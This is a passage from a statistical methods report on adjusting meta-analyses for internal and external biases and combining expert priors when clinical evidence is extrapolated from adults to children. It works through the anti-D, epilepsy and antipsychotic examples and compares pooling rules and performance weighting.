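This separation lets statisticians judge the internal biases and clinicians the external ones. The idealised protocol also leaves out the study's results, so the clinicians don't need to see them, which protects against double counting.

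### From a checklist to a range

One assessor fills in a checklist for each study, and the others read the original papers and discuss it until they agree on the facts. The checklist has five categories of internal bias:

- **Selection:** the groups differed from the start.
- **Performance:** the groups received different care apart from the treatment, perhaps because nobody was blinded.
- **Attrition:** exclusions and losses to follow-up differed between the groups.
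- **Detection:** the study measured outcomes differently in the two groups.
- **Other:** something in the report makes the assessor suspicious.

The four external categories are the rows of the table above. For each bias, the assessors also decide whether it is additive or proportional to the treatment's effect.

Each assessor then works alone. For an additive internal bias, the assessor supposes that the treatment does nothing and judges what effect the study would still appear to show. For an additive external bias, the assessor supposes that the treatment does nothing in the target setting and judges what effect the idealised study might still find. When evidence from adults is applied to children, the assessor has to imagine a drug that doesn't work in children and judge how well it might work in adults. Clinicians may find this hard, as the ODYSSEY clinicians did when they had to imagine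 two equally good HIV treatments.

Each assessor answers with a 67 per cent range, which the assessor thinks is twice as likely to contain the truth as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this level because people tend to judge moderate probabilities better than extreme ones. Assessors mark the range on a relative-risk scale with 1 in the middle. A mark of 0.5 on the left means the bias halves the apparent risk in the treated group, and 0.5 on the right means it halves the apparent risk in the control group.

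Before choosing numbers, assessors rate the bias in each direction as none, low (0.9 to 1), medium (0.7 to 0.9) or high (below 0.7). In a small study of a rare outcome, with ten events in each group, a range from 0.9 on the left to 0.9 on the right reduces precision as much as losing half an event per group. With 0.7 on both sides, the study is equivalent to one with 6.1 events per group, and with 0.5, to one with 2.9. A large study loses far more precision; by the same calculation, one with 100 events per group would be equivalent to one with about 14 if the range ran from 0.7 to 0.7.

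### Additive biases

The ranges have to go onto the log scale before the analyst can use them. Suppose an assessor marks 0.7 on the left and 0.9 on the right, because the bias probably flatters the treatment but could do the reverse. The limits are log(0.7) = −0.357 and log(1/0.9) = +0.105. Turner and colleagues treat a 67 per cent range as the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, so

**mean = (−0.357 + 0.105)/2 = −0.126**

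**standard deviation = (0.105 + 0.357)/2 = 0.231**

A bias is the study's effect minus the true effect, so it has the opposite sign to the shift. A mean bias of −0.126 corresponds to a shift of +0.126.

Let y be a study's estimate and s² its sampling variance. If the biases have means μⱼ and variances σⱼ² and are independent, then

**adjusted estimate = y − Σμⱼ**

**adjusted variance = s² + Σσⱼ²**

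The means shift each study's estimate, and the variances reduce its weight. A random-effects meta-analysis then combines the adjusted studies and adds a variance, τ², for differences the assessors have not explained.

The Hermann study had a log odds ratio of −1.42 with a variance of 0.60, which is an odds ratio of 0.24 (0.05 to 1.10). Adjusting for only the bias above changes the log odds ratio to −1.42 + 0.126 = −1.29 and the variance to 0.60 + 0.231² = 0.65. The odds ratio becomes 0.27 (0.06 to 1.34), and the study keeps 0.60/0.65, or 92 per cent, of its precision.

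The same bias would reduce the precision of a larger study by a much greater proportion. The largest of the eight, by MacKenzie and colleagues, had a variance of 0.12 and would keep only 69 per cent of its precision. For an internal bias, Turner and colleagues call this percentage a quality weight. It downweights a study as the exponent in a power prior does, but the analyst calculates it from a range that an assessor can defend instead of asking the assessor for it directly.

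Hermann's study had several additive biases, and the assessors expected most of the total bias to favour the treatment. After adjustment for all these biases, the odds ratio was 0.39 (0.05 to 3.04). This implies a total bias of about −0.48 on the log odds scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The assessors thought that an injection with no effect might well have appeared to cut the odds of sensitisation by more than a third.

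### Proportional biases

A study that gives too low a dose will make a good treatment look less effective, but it can't make a useless treatment look harmful. For biases of this kind, assessors estimate the factor by which the study reduces or exaggerates the log relative risk, marking a most likely value and a 67 per cent range.

With one factor β and one additive bias δ, the study estimates βθ + δ, where θ is the true effect in the target setting. The analyst therefore subtracts the additive bias and divides by the factor:

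**adjusted estimate = (y − μδ)/μβ**

**adjusted variance ≈ (s² + σδ² + θ²σβ²)/μβ²**

Here μβ and σβ are the mean and standard deviation of β, and the adjusted estimate replaces θ in the variance. The factor k in a proportional shift converts the source effect to the target effect, so it is roughly 1/β.

The women in Hermann's study had one injection instead of two, which all four assessors thought would reduce the effect. Suppose an assessor gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for the factor multiplying the effect, so that its mean is 0.80 and its standard deviation 0.10. Dividing the earlier estimate of −1.29 by 0.80 gives −1.62, an odds ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.27. The variance rises from 0.65 to 1.06. The division raises it to 1.02 (0.65/0.80²), and the assessor's uncertainty about the factor adds the remaining 0.04.

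Correcting for a weak dose therefore moves the estimate away from 1, while correcting for an additive bias that favours the treatment moves it towards 1. The real assessors also considered the larger dose in Hermann's study, which would exaggerate the effect, and false positive tests, which would understate it. These largely cancelled out, and the odds ratio after all adjustments was 0.37 (0.03 to 4.68).

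Assessors often class differences in relevance as proportional biases. In *Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children*, a later application of the method, the assessors classed all the external biases in one study as proportional and all the internal ones as additive.

### What happened to the eight studies

| Adjustment | Odds ratio for sensitisation | Effective events, treated | Effective events, control | τ² |
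|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) | 19.7 | 70.8 | 0.05 |
| Additive biases | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.57) | 10.4 | 36.1 | 0 |
| All biases | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) | 7.0 | 28.5 | 0 |

The effective number of events is the number of sensitisations that a single large unbiased study would need to give the same estimate and precision. The full adjustment cut this number by about 60 per cent and almost tripled the variance of the log odds ratio, but the evidence that the injection works remained strong.

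The combined estimate moved away from 1, even though the additive adjustment had moved most of the individual estimates towards it, largely because the weights changed. MacKenzie's study, one of the two on which NICE had based its advice, found a fairly modest effect, with an odds ratio of 0.44, and had about 38 per cent of the weight in the unadjusted analysis. The additive adjustment nearly doubled its standard error, and the proportional one multiplied it by a further 1.74. By a rough calculation from these figures, its final weight was little more than 10 per cent, so the studies that found larger effects counted for more.

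The fall in τ² to zero is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. Turner and colleagues treat τ² as a measure of success because a perfect adjustment would leave no unexplained differences between studies. But wide ranges from the assessors also reduce τ², because very uncertain results can differ a lot and still be consistent, and the full adjustment nearly tripled the typical variance within studies. It also cut the variance of the estimates themselves by 61 per cent, which is more encouraging, although the assessors had read the results before they gave their ranges.

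### Who made the judgements

The four assessors were the four authors. Their separate answers gave odds ratios of 0.26 (0.12 to 0.60), 0.25 (0.11 to 0.58), 0.26 (0.11 to 0.59) and 0.31 (0.14 to 0.70), and one study accounted for most of the gap between the last estimate and the others. The estimates agree closely, which is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the four had designed the method together and discussed every checklist, so they were likely to think alike. Their expertise covered only biostatistics and obstetrics, and they say they had least confidence in their judgements about dose and frequency.

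A second panel provides a better test. In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* (Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2012), three biostatisticians and an obstetrician judged the internal biases, and four people who knew about anti-D judged the external ones. For the same eight studies, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.31 (0.16 to 0.61), compared with 0.25 in 2009. The main analysis restored the two studies that shared a control group, and adjustment moved its odds ratio from 0.25 (0.18 to 0.36) to 0.31 (0.17 to 0.56).

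The first panel's adjustments moved the estimate away from 1, and the second panel's moved it towards 1. The difference is small compared with the width of the intervals, and both panels supported the injection. They disagreed much more about which studies deserved attention. In the later analysis, MacKenzie's study had 31 per cent of the weight, the most of any study. Reporting only the combined odds ratio would hide this disagreement.

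Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues also asked the anti-D specialists about dose schedules that no study had tested. The specialists rated each schedule from 0 (no better than usual care) to 1 (prevents every sensitisation during pregnancy). The analysts related these ratings to the results for the five schedules with data, then used the relationship to predict results for the others. The predicted odds ratio was 0.18 (0.03 to 0.53) for two doses of 1,250 units and 0.42 (0.17 to 0.73) for a single dose of 1,500 units. The intervals overlap so much that the predictions are more useful for planning a trial than for choosing a dose.

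The method takes a lot of time. According to Turner and colleagues' 2009 paper, each study required an hour of elicitation and at least an hour of preparation from every assessor, plus at least three hours from the person who completed the checklist. Eight studies with four assessors would therefore take about 88 hours. At the same rate, the 255 adult trials of antipsychotics in the earlier case would take about 2,800 hours. Wilks, Mander and colleagues (2011), in *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, used ten assessors for a question about children's diet and body fat, but had only six studies.

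### Are the biases independent?

Variances add up only if the biases are independent. Turner and colleagues chose their categories with this in mind, because assessors would find correlations hard to judge. They admit that this did not always work. Dose and timing both affect how much anti-D is in the blood when it matters, and they think it would have been better to treat the two as a single bias. The "other" category may also be correlated with the rest, positively if studies with many visible flaws tend to have hidden ones too, or negatively if the visible flaws leave little room for more.

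Suppose a study has four additive biases, each with the standard deviation of 0.231 from the worked example. If they are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 0.46. A correlation of 0.3 between each pair raises it to 0.64, and a correlation of −0.2 lowers it to 0.29. If the biases within a study are positively correlated, the study should therefore have less weight than the method gives it.

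Correlation between studies matters more, because the meta-analysis relies on their biases partly cancelling out. This is doubtful for anti-D, because none of the studies was blinded and five of the eight compared treated women with women from earlier years. If antenatal care was improving anyway, all five would have overestimated the injection's benefit.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Treat the eight studies as equally precise and equally prone to bias, and choose the bias variance that reproduces the published interval after additive adjustment:

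| Correlation between the studies' biases | Odds ratio after additive adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.57) |
| 0.2 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.75) |
| 0.5 | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.99) |

With a correlation of 0.5 across studies, the strong evidence for the injection becomes borderline. Turner and colleagues call their variance adjustment "conservative" because they expect this correlation to be positive. The word could mislead, because they mean that the adjustment is too small and the studies should count for less.

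The difference between adults and children applies to all the adult trials, so the analyst should still ask about it once, for the combined evidence. The analyst should keep the study-by-study method for differences that vary between the trials, such as dose or blinding.

### Deciding whether to extrapolate in epilepsy

In *A quantitative framework to inform extrapolation decisions in children*, Wadsworth, Hampson and colleagues (2020) used elicited external biases to help decide whether a new trial in children is needed. If an epilepsy drug has similar exposure-response curves in children and adults, doctors can choose a dose that gives children the same drug concentration as adults and rely on the adult evidence that the drug works.

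*Modeling and simulations to support dose selection for eslicarbazepine acetate therapy in pediatric patients* describes an analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration and academic partners, which found that the relationships in adults also hold in children aged four and over with partial-onset seizures. The agency now accepts adult evidence of effectiveness for these children if the drug is approved for adults, the dose gives children concentrations similar to those in adults, and a long-term study has examined safety.

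Wadsworth and colleagues use trials in adults and adolescents to compare adults with younger children. A meta-analysis of the trials shows how much the exposure-response relationships differ in the patients studied. Experts then judge the external biases that arise because those patients are not the ones of interest. After adjusting the analysis for these biases, the team calculates the probability that average responses in adults and younger children are similar enough, both on placebo and at an effective concentration. According to Wadsworth's summary of a 2018 talk on the method, a high probability supports complete extrapolation, and a low one suggests collecting more data in children first.

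An invented example shows how much the experts' judgement can affect the result. Suppose the estimated difference between adults and adolescents in the trials is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.08, and anything within 0.20 of zero counts as similar. If younger children were the same as adolescents, the probability that they are similar to adults would be 97 per cent. Now suppose the experts expect younger children to differ from adults by a further 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected difference from adults rises to 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the probability of similarity falls to 77 per cent.

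If the response has a 77 per cent probability of being similar on placebo and a 77 per cent probability of being similar at the effective concentration, the chance that both are similar is about 60 per cent if the two are independent, but could be as high as 77 per cent if they are strongly positively correlated. Assuming independence would then make a regulator too reluctant to extrapolate, whereas across the anti-D studies it makes the analyst too confident.

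### Comparing opinions with data

For internal biases, analysts can compare experts' answers with the results of past trials. The ROBES database holds 228 meta-analyses in which reviewers rated each trial's risk of bias. It shows how much more favourable the results of poorly rated trials tend to be. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, used 64 of these meta-analyses, with 866 trials, to predict the bias in a new trial with any given combination of ratings. They also asked 12 reviewers and methodologists to estimate the bias in trials of immunoglobulin to prevent sepsis in premature or very small babies, and in trials of antidepressants for people with a physical illness.

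The table gives the median size and median spread of the bias across trials. A bias below 1 means flaws in the trials exaggerate the benefit. For immunoglobulin, where a lower odds ratio is better, a bias of 0.85 multiplies the odds ratio by 0.85. For antidepressants, where a higher odds ratio is better, a bias below 1 raises the odds ratio, so adjusting for it lowers the estimate.

| | Immunoglobulin | Antidepressants |
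|---|---|---|
| Typical bias, from data | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Typical bias, from opinion | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation, from data | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation, from opinion | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Odds ratio, unadjusted | 0.58 (0.27 to 1.00) | 2.56 (1.94 to 3.54) |
| Odds ratio, adjusted from data | 0.78 (0.35 to 1.22) | 2.30 (1.71 to 2.77) |
| Odds ratio, adjusted from opinion | 0.67 (0.32 to 1.07) | 2.24 (1.69 to 3.08) |

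The experts expected slightly less bias than the data indicated and were about twice as uncertain. Experts are usually overconfident, but these showed the opposite tendency, perhaps because the question was unfamiliar. The two adjustments gave nearly the same answer for antidepressants but differed more for immunoglobulin. A typical bias of 0.85 would by itself move the immunoglobulin odds ratio only from 0.58 to about 0.68, so the rest of the move to 0.78 must come from changes in the weight given to each trial.

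Experts do less well at telling which of two trials is the more biased. In *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* (Turner, Rhodes and colleagues, 2020), six assessors compared pairs of trials from the same meta-analysis. The researchers had chosen the two trials with the highest and lowest estimated bias, but in 68 per cent of judgements the assessors rated them as equally biased. When they did choose one, this is how often they agreed with the data:

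| Source of bias | Chose one trial as more biased | Agreed with the data |
|---|---|---|
| How the trial generated its random sequence | 36 of 90 | 23 (64%; the paper prints 59%) |
| Whether staff could foresee the next allocation | 14 of 90 | 11 (79%) |
| Blinding | 24 of 90 | 19 (79%) |
| Missing outcomes | 41 of 90 | 23 (56%) |

Overall they agreed in 76 of 115 cases, or 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues conclude that adding opinion to the data may not reduce uncertainty much. But the comparison was hard on the assessors, because they saw only summaries of the trials, and in more than half of the pairs the reviewers' ratings differed on at most one source of bias. The data also don't show the true bias in any trial, since the estimates depend on a model and on those same ratings.

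External biases cannot all be estimated from a database, because no database could cover every combination of source study and target question, as Turner and colleagues pointed out in 2009. An analyst with limited expert time could therefore estimate the internal biases from data and ask the experts only about the external ones.

Showing experts the data before they answer makes them agree more with one another. When the 12 assessors in Rhodes and colleagues' exercise marked their ranges on a blank scale, real differences between trials accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in their answers about immunoglobulin and 19 per cent for antidepressants. Most of the rest came from differences between assessors. When they marked their ranges on a graph of the data-based distribution, the figures rose to 65 and 79 per cent. But no assessor's range went beyond the edges of the graph, so some of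 this agreement may be due to anchoring.

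## Combining experts who disagree

The assessors in those bias exercises often differed more from one another than the trials did. An analysis of the target data usually needs a single prior, so someone has to combine the answers. Morgan and colleagues found ten ways of doing this. In 12 of the publications they reviewed, the experts agreed on a prior in discussion, and in 17 the analysts pooled separate answers mathematically. Different pooling rules can give the same best guess for the shift but very different spreads, so the choice of rule partly determines how much source evidence the analyst borrows.

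### What each rule does to the spread

Suppose 22 experts each give a normal distribution for the shift on a symptom scale, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Their best guesses have a standard deviation of 4 points.

A linear pool averages the experts' probability densities fₕ, using weights wₕ that add up to 1:

**f(θ) = Σ wₕ fₕ(θ)**

The prior's variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their best guesses, so the prior is wider when the experts disagree more. Here the variance is 36 + 16 = 52, which gives a standard deviation of 7.2.

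A logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, after raising each to the power of its weight:

**f(θ) ∝ Π fₕ(θ)^wₕ**

For normal distributions, the pooled precision is the weighted average of the experts' precisions, so the pooled standard deviation is 6 points no matter how far apart their best guesses are.

| Rule | What the analyst does | Standard deviation of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | Averages the densities | 7.2 |
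| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | Multiplies the densities | 6 |
| Median of parameters | Takes the median best guess and the median standard deviation | 6 |
| Random-effects mean | Estimates the experts' average answer | about 1.5 |
| Cooke's performance weights | Forms a linear pool, with more weight on experts who did well on test questions | 6 if one expert gets all the weight |

Morgan and colleagues warn that when experts' distributions barely overlap, a logarithmic pool can put most of its probability between them, where no expert expects the truth to lie. Averaging the experts' percentiles has the same fault. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) describe one expert with a 90 per cent range from 0 to 1 and another with a range from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow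 as either expert's and outside both. Cooke and colleagues call averaging percentiles a severe mistake, though some forecasting researchers recommend it.

Combining experts' best guesses can give a poor estimate even when the analyst doesn't need the spread. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of their medians was 533. The median of the linear pool was close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that such guesses have so many extreme outliers that adding experts can make their average worse. Guesses of log odds ratios probably have fewer outliers than guesses of counts, but the analyst still needs whole distributions to set the downweighting.

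### The model for the 22 psychiatrists

Evrenoglou and colleagues combined the psychiatrists' answers about antipsychotics as if each answer were a small study in a meta-analysis. Expert h gave an expected change xₕⱼ in the symptom score for drug j, with standard deviation sdₕⱼ and an overall confidence rating γₕ. The model is

**xₕⱼ ~ N(cₕⱼ, sdₕⱼ²/γₕ)**

**dₕⱼ ~ N(ξⱼ, σ²), where dₕⱼ = cₕⱼ/S**

Here cₕⱼ is the expert's underlying view, and S, the median standard deviation of patients' scores in the trials, converts points to the standardised scale. The average view of drug j is ξⱼ, and σ measures how much the experts differ. The analysts subtracted the placebo value from ξⱼ before working out the shift.

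The problem is in the first line. In a meta-analysis, a study's variance describes sampling error, which averages out as studies accumulate. An expert's standard deviation describes doubt about the true answer, and the experts share much of that doubt because they have read the same trials. If the confidence ratings are all 1 and σ corresponds to 4 points, the standard error of the average is √((6² + 4²)/22), or 1.5 points. With 100 such experts, it would be 0.7 points. Asking more psychiatrists would therefore make the shift look almost certain, even with no new trial data from children.

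The answers in this example suggest that the experts are not independent. If each answer had its own random error with a standard deviation of 6 points, the 22 best guesses would have a standard deviation of at least 6, but theirs is only 4. A meta-analysis would usually estimate σ as zero here, which lowers the standard error to 1.3. A better explanation is that the experts share part of their error. If each expert's total error has a standard deviation of 6, the variance of the shared part is 36 − 16 = 20, and only the remaining 16 averages out. The error of the group average then has a standard deviation of √(20 + 16/22), or 4.6 points.

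By this calculation, the linear pool's 7.2 is too wide if the experts are well calibrated. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so some extra width is a sensible precaution, but that reasoning does not justify a standard error of 1.5.

The difference can change a conclusion. Dividing by a patient standard deviation of about 21 points turns 1.5 into 0.07 and 7.2 into 0.34 on the standardised scale. Suppose the effects in the report's first worked example are on that scale and the expected shift is still +0.10. The estimate for children is then −0.37 (−0.60 to −0.15) with the smaller value, a clear benefit, but −0.28 (−0.73 to +0.17) with the larger, an interval which includes zero. In the antipsychotic analysis, the prior also included the variation between adult trials, which would have made up for some of the missing uncertainty.

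The psychiatrists rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the model divides each expert's variance by that rating, but Evrenoglou and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled it first. An expert with a standard deviation of 6 and a confidence of 8 would have an effective standard deviation of 6.7 if the analysts entered 0.8, and 2.1 if they entered 8. With raw ratings, the model would treat every expert who answered above 1 as more certain than their stated standard deviation implied. An analyst who reuses the model should check the scale in the published code. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, the rating may count the same doubt twice, because a hesitant expert has probably already given a larger standard deviation.

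The average view ξⱼ is still a reasonable centre for the prior. The analyst can keep it and take the spread from the linear pool.

### Medians and the typical expert

Medians avoid the false precision of the random-effects mean, because if 22 experts each give a standard deviation of 6 points, the median is still 6. In the HIV case, *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* took the median of the 13 clinicians' weights to represent a "typical" expert. For the anti-D studies, Turner and colleagues first added up the biases each assessor had estimated, because two assessors might put the same flaw in different categories. They then took the medians of the four assessors' means and standard deviations.

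A prior for a typical expert leaves out the disagreement between experts. Morgan and colleagues call such methods "ad hoc" and say it is unclear how a median allows for uncertainty. If six of the 13 HIV clinicians had wanted no borrowing, the median would still have been a weight chosen by one of the other seven. The median alone would not have shown this split, but the trial's rule about how closely the weights had to agree would have detected it.

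The omission hardly mattered in the HIV case. The middle half of the clinicians expected a difference of −7 to −5 points in younger children, which suggests that the clinicians' best guesses had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Allowing for this variation would lower the weight on the older children by only about 2 percentage points. Using medians is harmless when experts differ this little compared with their own uncertainty, but the linear pool is safer when they differ more.

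### Weighting experts by their performance

An analyst who suspects that some experts are better than others can test them with Roger Cooke's Classical Model. The experts first answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers but they do not. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall in these bins 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively.

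The calibration score compares these expected proportions pₖ with the observed proportions sₖ over N seed questions:

**T = 2N Σ sₖ log(sₖ/pₖ)**

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 indicates good calibration, and a score near 0 indicates a T that a perfectly calibrated expert would be unlikely to get.

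The information score is higher for narrower distributions. For each question, the analyst sets a range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, plus a margin. If rₖ is the fraction of that range in bin k, the score is the average of Σ pₖ log(pₖ/rₖ) over the questions. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90 per cent ranges.

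An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table shows three invented experts who answered ten seed questions. Their information scores are also invented.

| Answers in each bin | Truth inside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 81% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

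Calibration dominates the weighting, so the third expert's narrow ranges add almost no weight. The analyst can also exclude experts who fall below a cut-off, usually chosen to give the pooled distribution the best combined score on the seed questions. This often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 published studies and found that 75 per cent of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

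### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

In early comparisons, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that these comparisons used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. A method that chooses experts for their answers to certain questions will naturally do well when tested on the same questions.

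Cooke and colleagues have since tested performance weights on questions not used to set them. For each of 49 studies, with 530 experts in total, they calculated the weights from about 80 per cent of the seed questions and scored the pools on the rest, repeating this for different splits. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 studies. Their score was typically 1.6 times that of equal weights, and the advantage was largest in studies with one very well-calibrated expert.

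This answers the objection about reusing questions, but the combined score is still Cooke's. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither figure is bad. The performance-weighted pools had the higher combined score because they were narrower. That is a mixed recommendation for a prior on the shift, where the usual danger is borrowing too much.

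The number of seed questions is also in dispute. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the critics Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten questions cannot show whether an expert is calibrated and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke and colleagues responded by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels almost never showed differences between experts as large as those in the real panels. So some experts really are better, though a short test may still pick the wrong one.

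The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of experts. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) looked at where the truth fell within the distributions given by 20 ice-sheet experts. Differences between the 16 questions accounted for 55 per cent of the variation, and differences between experts for less than 2 per cent.

Related questions make this worse, because one surprise can make every expert wrong on several at once. The calibration score assumes independent questions. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should fail only 5 per cent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although that estimate depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence.

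Calleo also compared the weights on 40 new simulated questions, using a standard score for percentiles instead of Cooke's. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 14 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, which discards most of the panel, the error ranged from 6 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher than with equal weights. Correcting the scores for related questions made them fairer to the experts but did not improve the forecasts. If these simulations are a good guide, performance weights are useful without the cut-off.

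In extrapolation, Cooke's method is easiest to apply where experts are least needed. The best seed questions for a shift between adults and children would be the differences seen with other drugs, provided the experts did not already know them. But an analyst with ten such differences could use them directly to estimate the between-population standard deviation. Morgan and colleagues note that in a rare disease it is hard to find questions close enough to the real one to be a fair test. Equal weights seem the better default there.

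### A separate prior for each physician

Combining experts also requires care when each expert judges two related quantities. Thall, Ursino and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms*, developed a method for a French trial of 70 children with nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease. The trial compared cyclophosphamide with mycophenolate, which is less toxic. Before the trial began, 17 physicians each placed stickers on a chart to give a distribution for each drug's response rate (the chips-in-bins method).

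Thall and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each chart, with a mean and a precision. They then added two hidden effects for each physician k, which apply to both drugs j:

**logit(meanⱼₖ) = aⱼₖ + uₖ**

**log(precisionⱼₖ) = bⱼₖ + vₖ**

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The values aⱼₖ and bⱼₖ describe the physician's answers about drug j. The term uₖ allows for a general tendency to expect high or low response rates, and vₖ allows for a tendency to be too certain or too cautious. Averaging over uₖ and vₖ gives each physician a joint prior in which the two response rates are correlated. The overall prior is a linear pool of the 17 joint priors.

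For a physician who expects a 50 per cent response on both drugs, with a typical precision of 50, the published values imply that the hidden effects raise the standard deviation for each drug from about 7 to about 17 percentage points. Each estimate is therefore far less certain in the model than the stickers indicated. But most of the added error is common to both drugs and cancels in the comparison, so the standard deviation of the difference rises only from about 10 to 11 points.

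The same device would suit separate questions about adults and children, and would have suited the psychiatrists' answers. The model for those answers treats an expert's errors for a drug and for placebo as unrelated, although the shift depends on the difference between drug and placebo. But the effects do not link one physician to another. Thall and colleagues treat the 17 physicians as independent draws, and the prior avoids false precision only because the final step is a linear pool.

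In a simulated trial, adding 17 artificial physicians who resembled the real ones raised the probability that mycophenolate was at most 5 percentage points worse than cyclophosphamide only from 0.92 to 0.93. By contrast, doubling the panel in the psychiatrists' model would have cut the standard error by almost a third.

Thall and colleagues also tried weighting the physicians equally, by experience, and by how well their answers matched the trial data. The results barely differed, and they recommend equal weights. Weighting by agreement with the trial data would in any case use those data twice.

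### When to keep the analyses separate

Some disagreements should not be averaged. Suppose half of a panel thinks a drug's target is fully developed in children and gives a shift of 0.00 (0.05). The other half thinks it is not and gives +0.50 (0.05). With the adult and child results from the first worked example, the estimates for children are:

| Prior for the shift | Estimate for children |
|---|---|
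| First group only | −0.46 (−0.67 to −0.26) |
| Second group only | −0.02 (−0.23 to +0.18) |
| Logarithmic pool | −0.24 (−0.45 to −0.04) |
| Linear pool | Two peaks, near −0.46 and −0.02, with a mean of −0.22 |

The logarithmic pool gives an estimate, with some confidence, of a modest benefit that neither group expected. The linear pool represents the disagreement better, but its mean falls between the peaks, and a reader who saw only that mean and a single interval would not learn that the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the groups. Two separate analyses, one with each group's prior, show that the answer depends on a biological question, which a laboratory study might settle sooner than another trial.

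Morgan and colleagues describe the practice of splitting a divided panel into optimists and pessimists, and point out that the two groups' priors may lead to conflicting conclusions, which is a problem for a regulator who must approve or refuse the drug. The linear pool can then serve as the main analysis, with the separate results reported beside it. Morgan and colleagues also worry that equal weighting leaves the prior too wide to help a small trial in a rare disease, but a narrow prior would misrepresent what specialists know if they disagree that much.

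Separate analyses are most useful when the experts' distributions barely overlap, when their reasons contradict each other, or when the conclusion changes from one expert to the next. Before splitting a panel, the analyst should check that the experts understood the question the same way. If the best guesses differ by less than the experts' own standard deviations, as in the example with 22 experts, a linear pool is usually enough. The analyst should write down the rule before the target results arrive, as in the HIV trial.

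## Checking the prior before and after the target data

Even a carefully elicited and pooled prior can be stronger or more optimistic than the experts realise. The analyst should look for these faults before the target results arrive, when nobody knows which correction would favour the treatment. Other checks can be done only once the target data are available.

### Counting the prior in patients

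The prior for children in the first worked example was a log odds ratio of −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.18. To express it as an effective sample size, the analyst can start from the children's trial. Its standard error of 0.30 is roughly what 100 children in each arm would give if 40 in 100 untreated children had a bad outcome. A trial with one child per arm would then have a variance of 100 × 0.30², or 9, so the prior is worth

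**9/0.0325 = 277 children per arm.**

The prior therefore outweighs the trial by almost three to one. In *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects*, Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) suggest concentrating on priors that carry less information than the target trial, because it may not be acceptable for the source to contribute more than the trial does. To meet that limit here, the between-population standard deviation would have to be at least 0.28 instead of 0.15. The HIV analysis would also have exceeded the limit, since it borrowed the equivalent of 301 older children for a group of 85. An analyst who widens a prior to satisfy such a limit is applying a policy, and should report that change separately from the expert's judgement.

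The effective sample size of a mixture prior depends on the definition used. For example, an equal mixture of the prior above and a vague distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 is worth 16 children per arm when variances are compared, but about 89 by the expected local-information ratio, which averages the curvature of the log prior. Any report of an effective sample size should therefore name the method.

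### Showing experts what their prior predicts

Few clinicians can judge a standard deviation of 0.18, but they can judge a trial result. Before the trial, the predicted result is centred on −0.40, with a standard deviation that combines the prior's uncertainty and the trial's sampling error:

√(0.18² + 0.30²) = 0.35.

The prior's 95 per cent range runs from −1.09 to +0.29. If 40 of 100 untreated children have a bad outcome, the prior predicts about 31 bad outcomes among 100 treated children, with a range from 18 to 47. It also implies a one in eight chance that the trial will favour the control. If the expert finds 47 bad outcomes absurd, or would not be surprised by 55, the prior does not match their beliefs.

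### Comparing the prior with other trials

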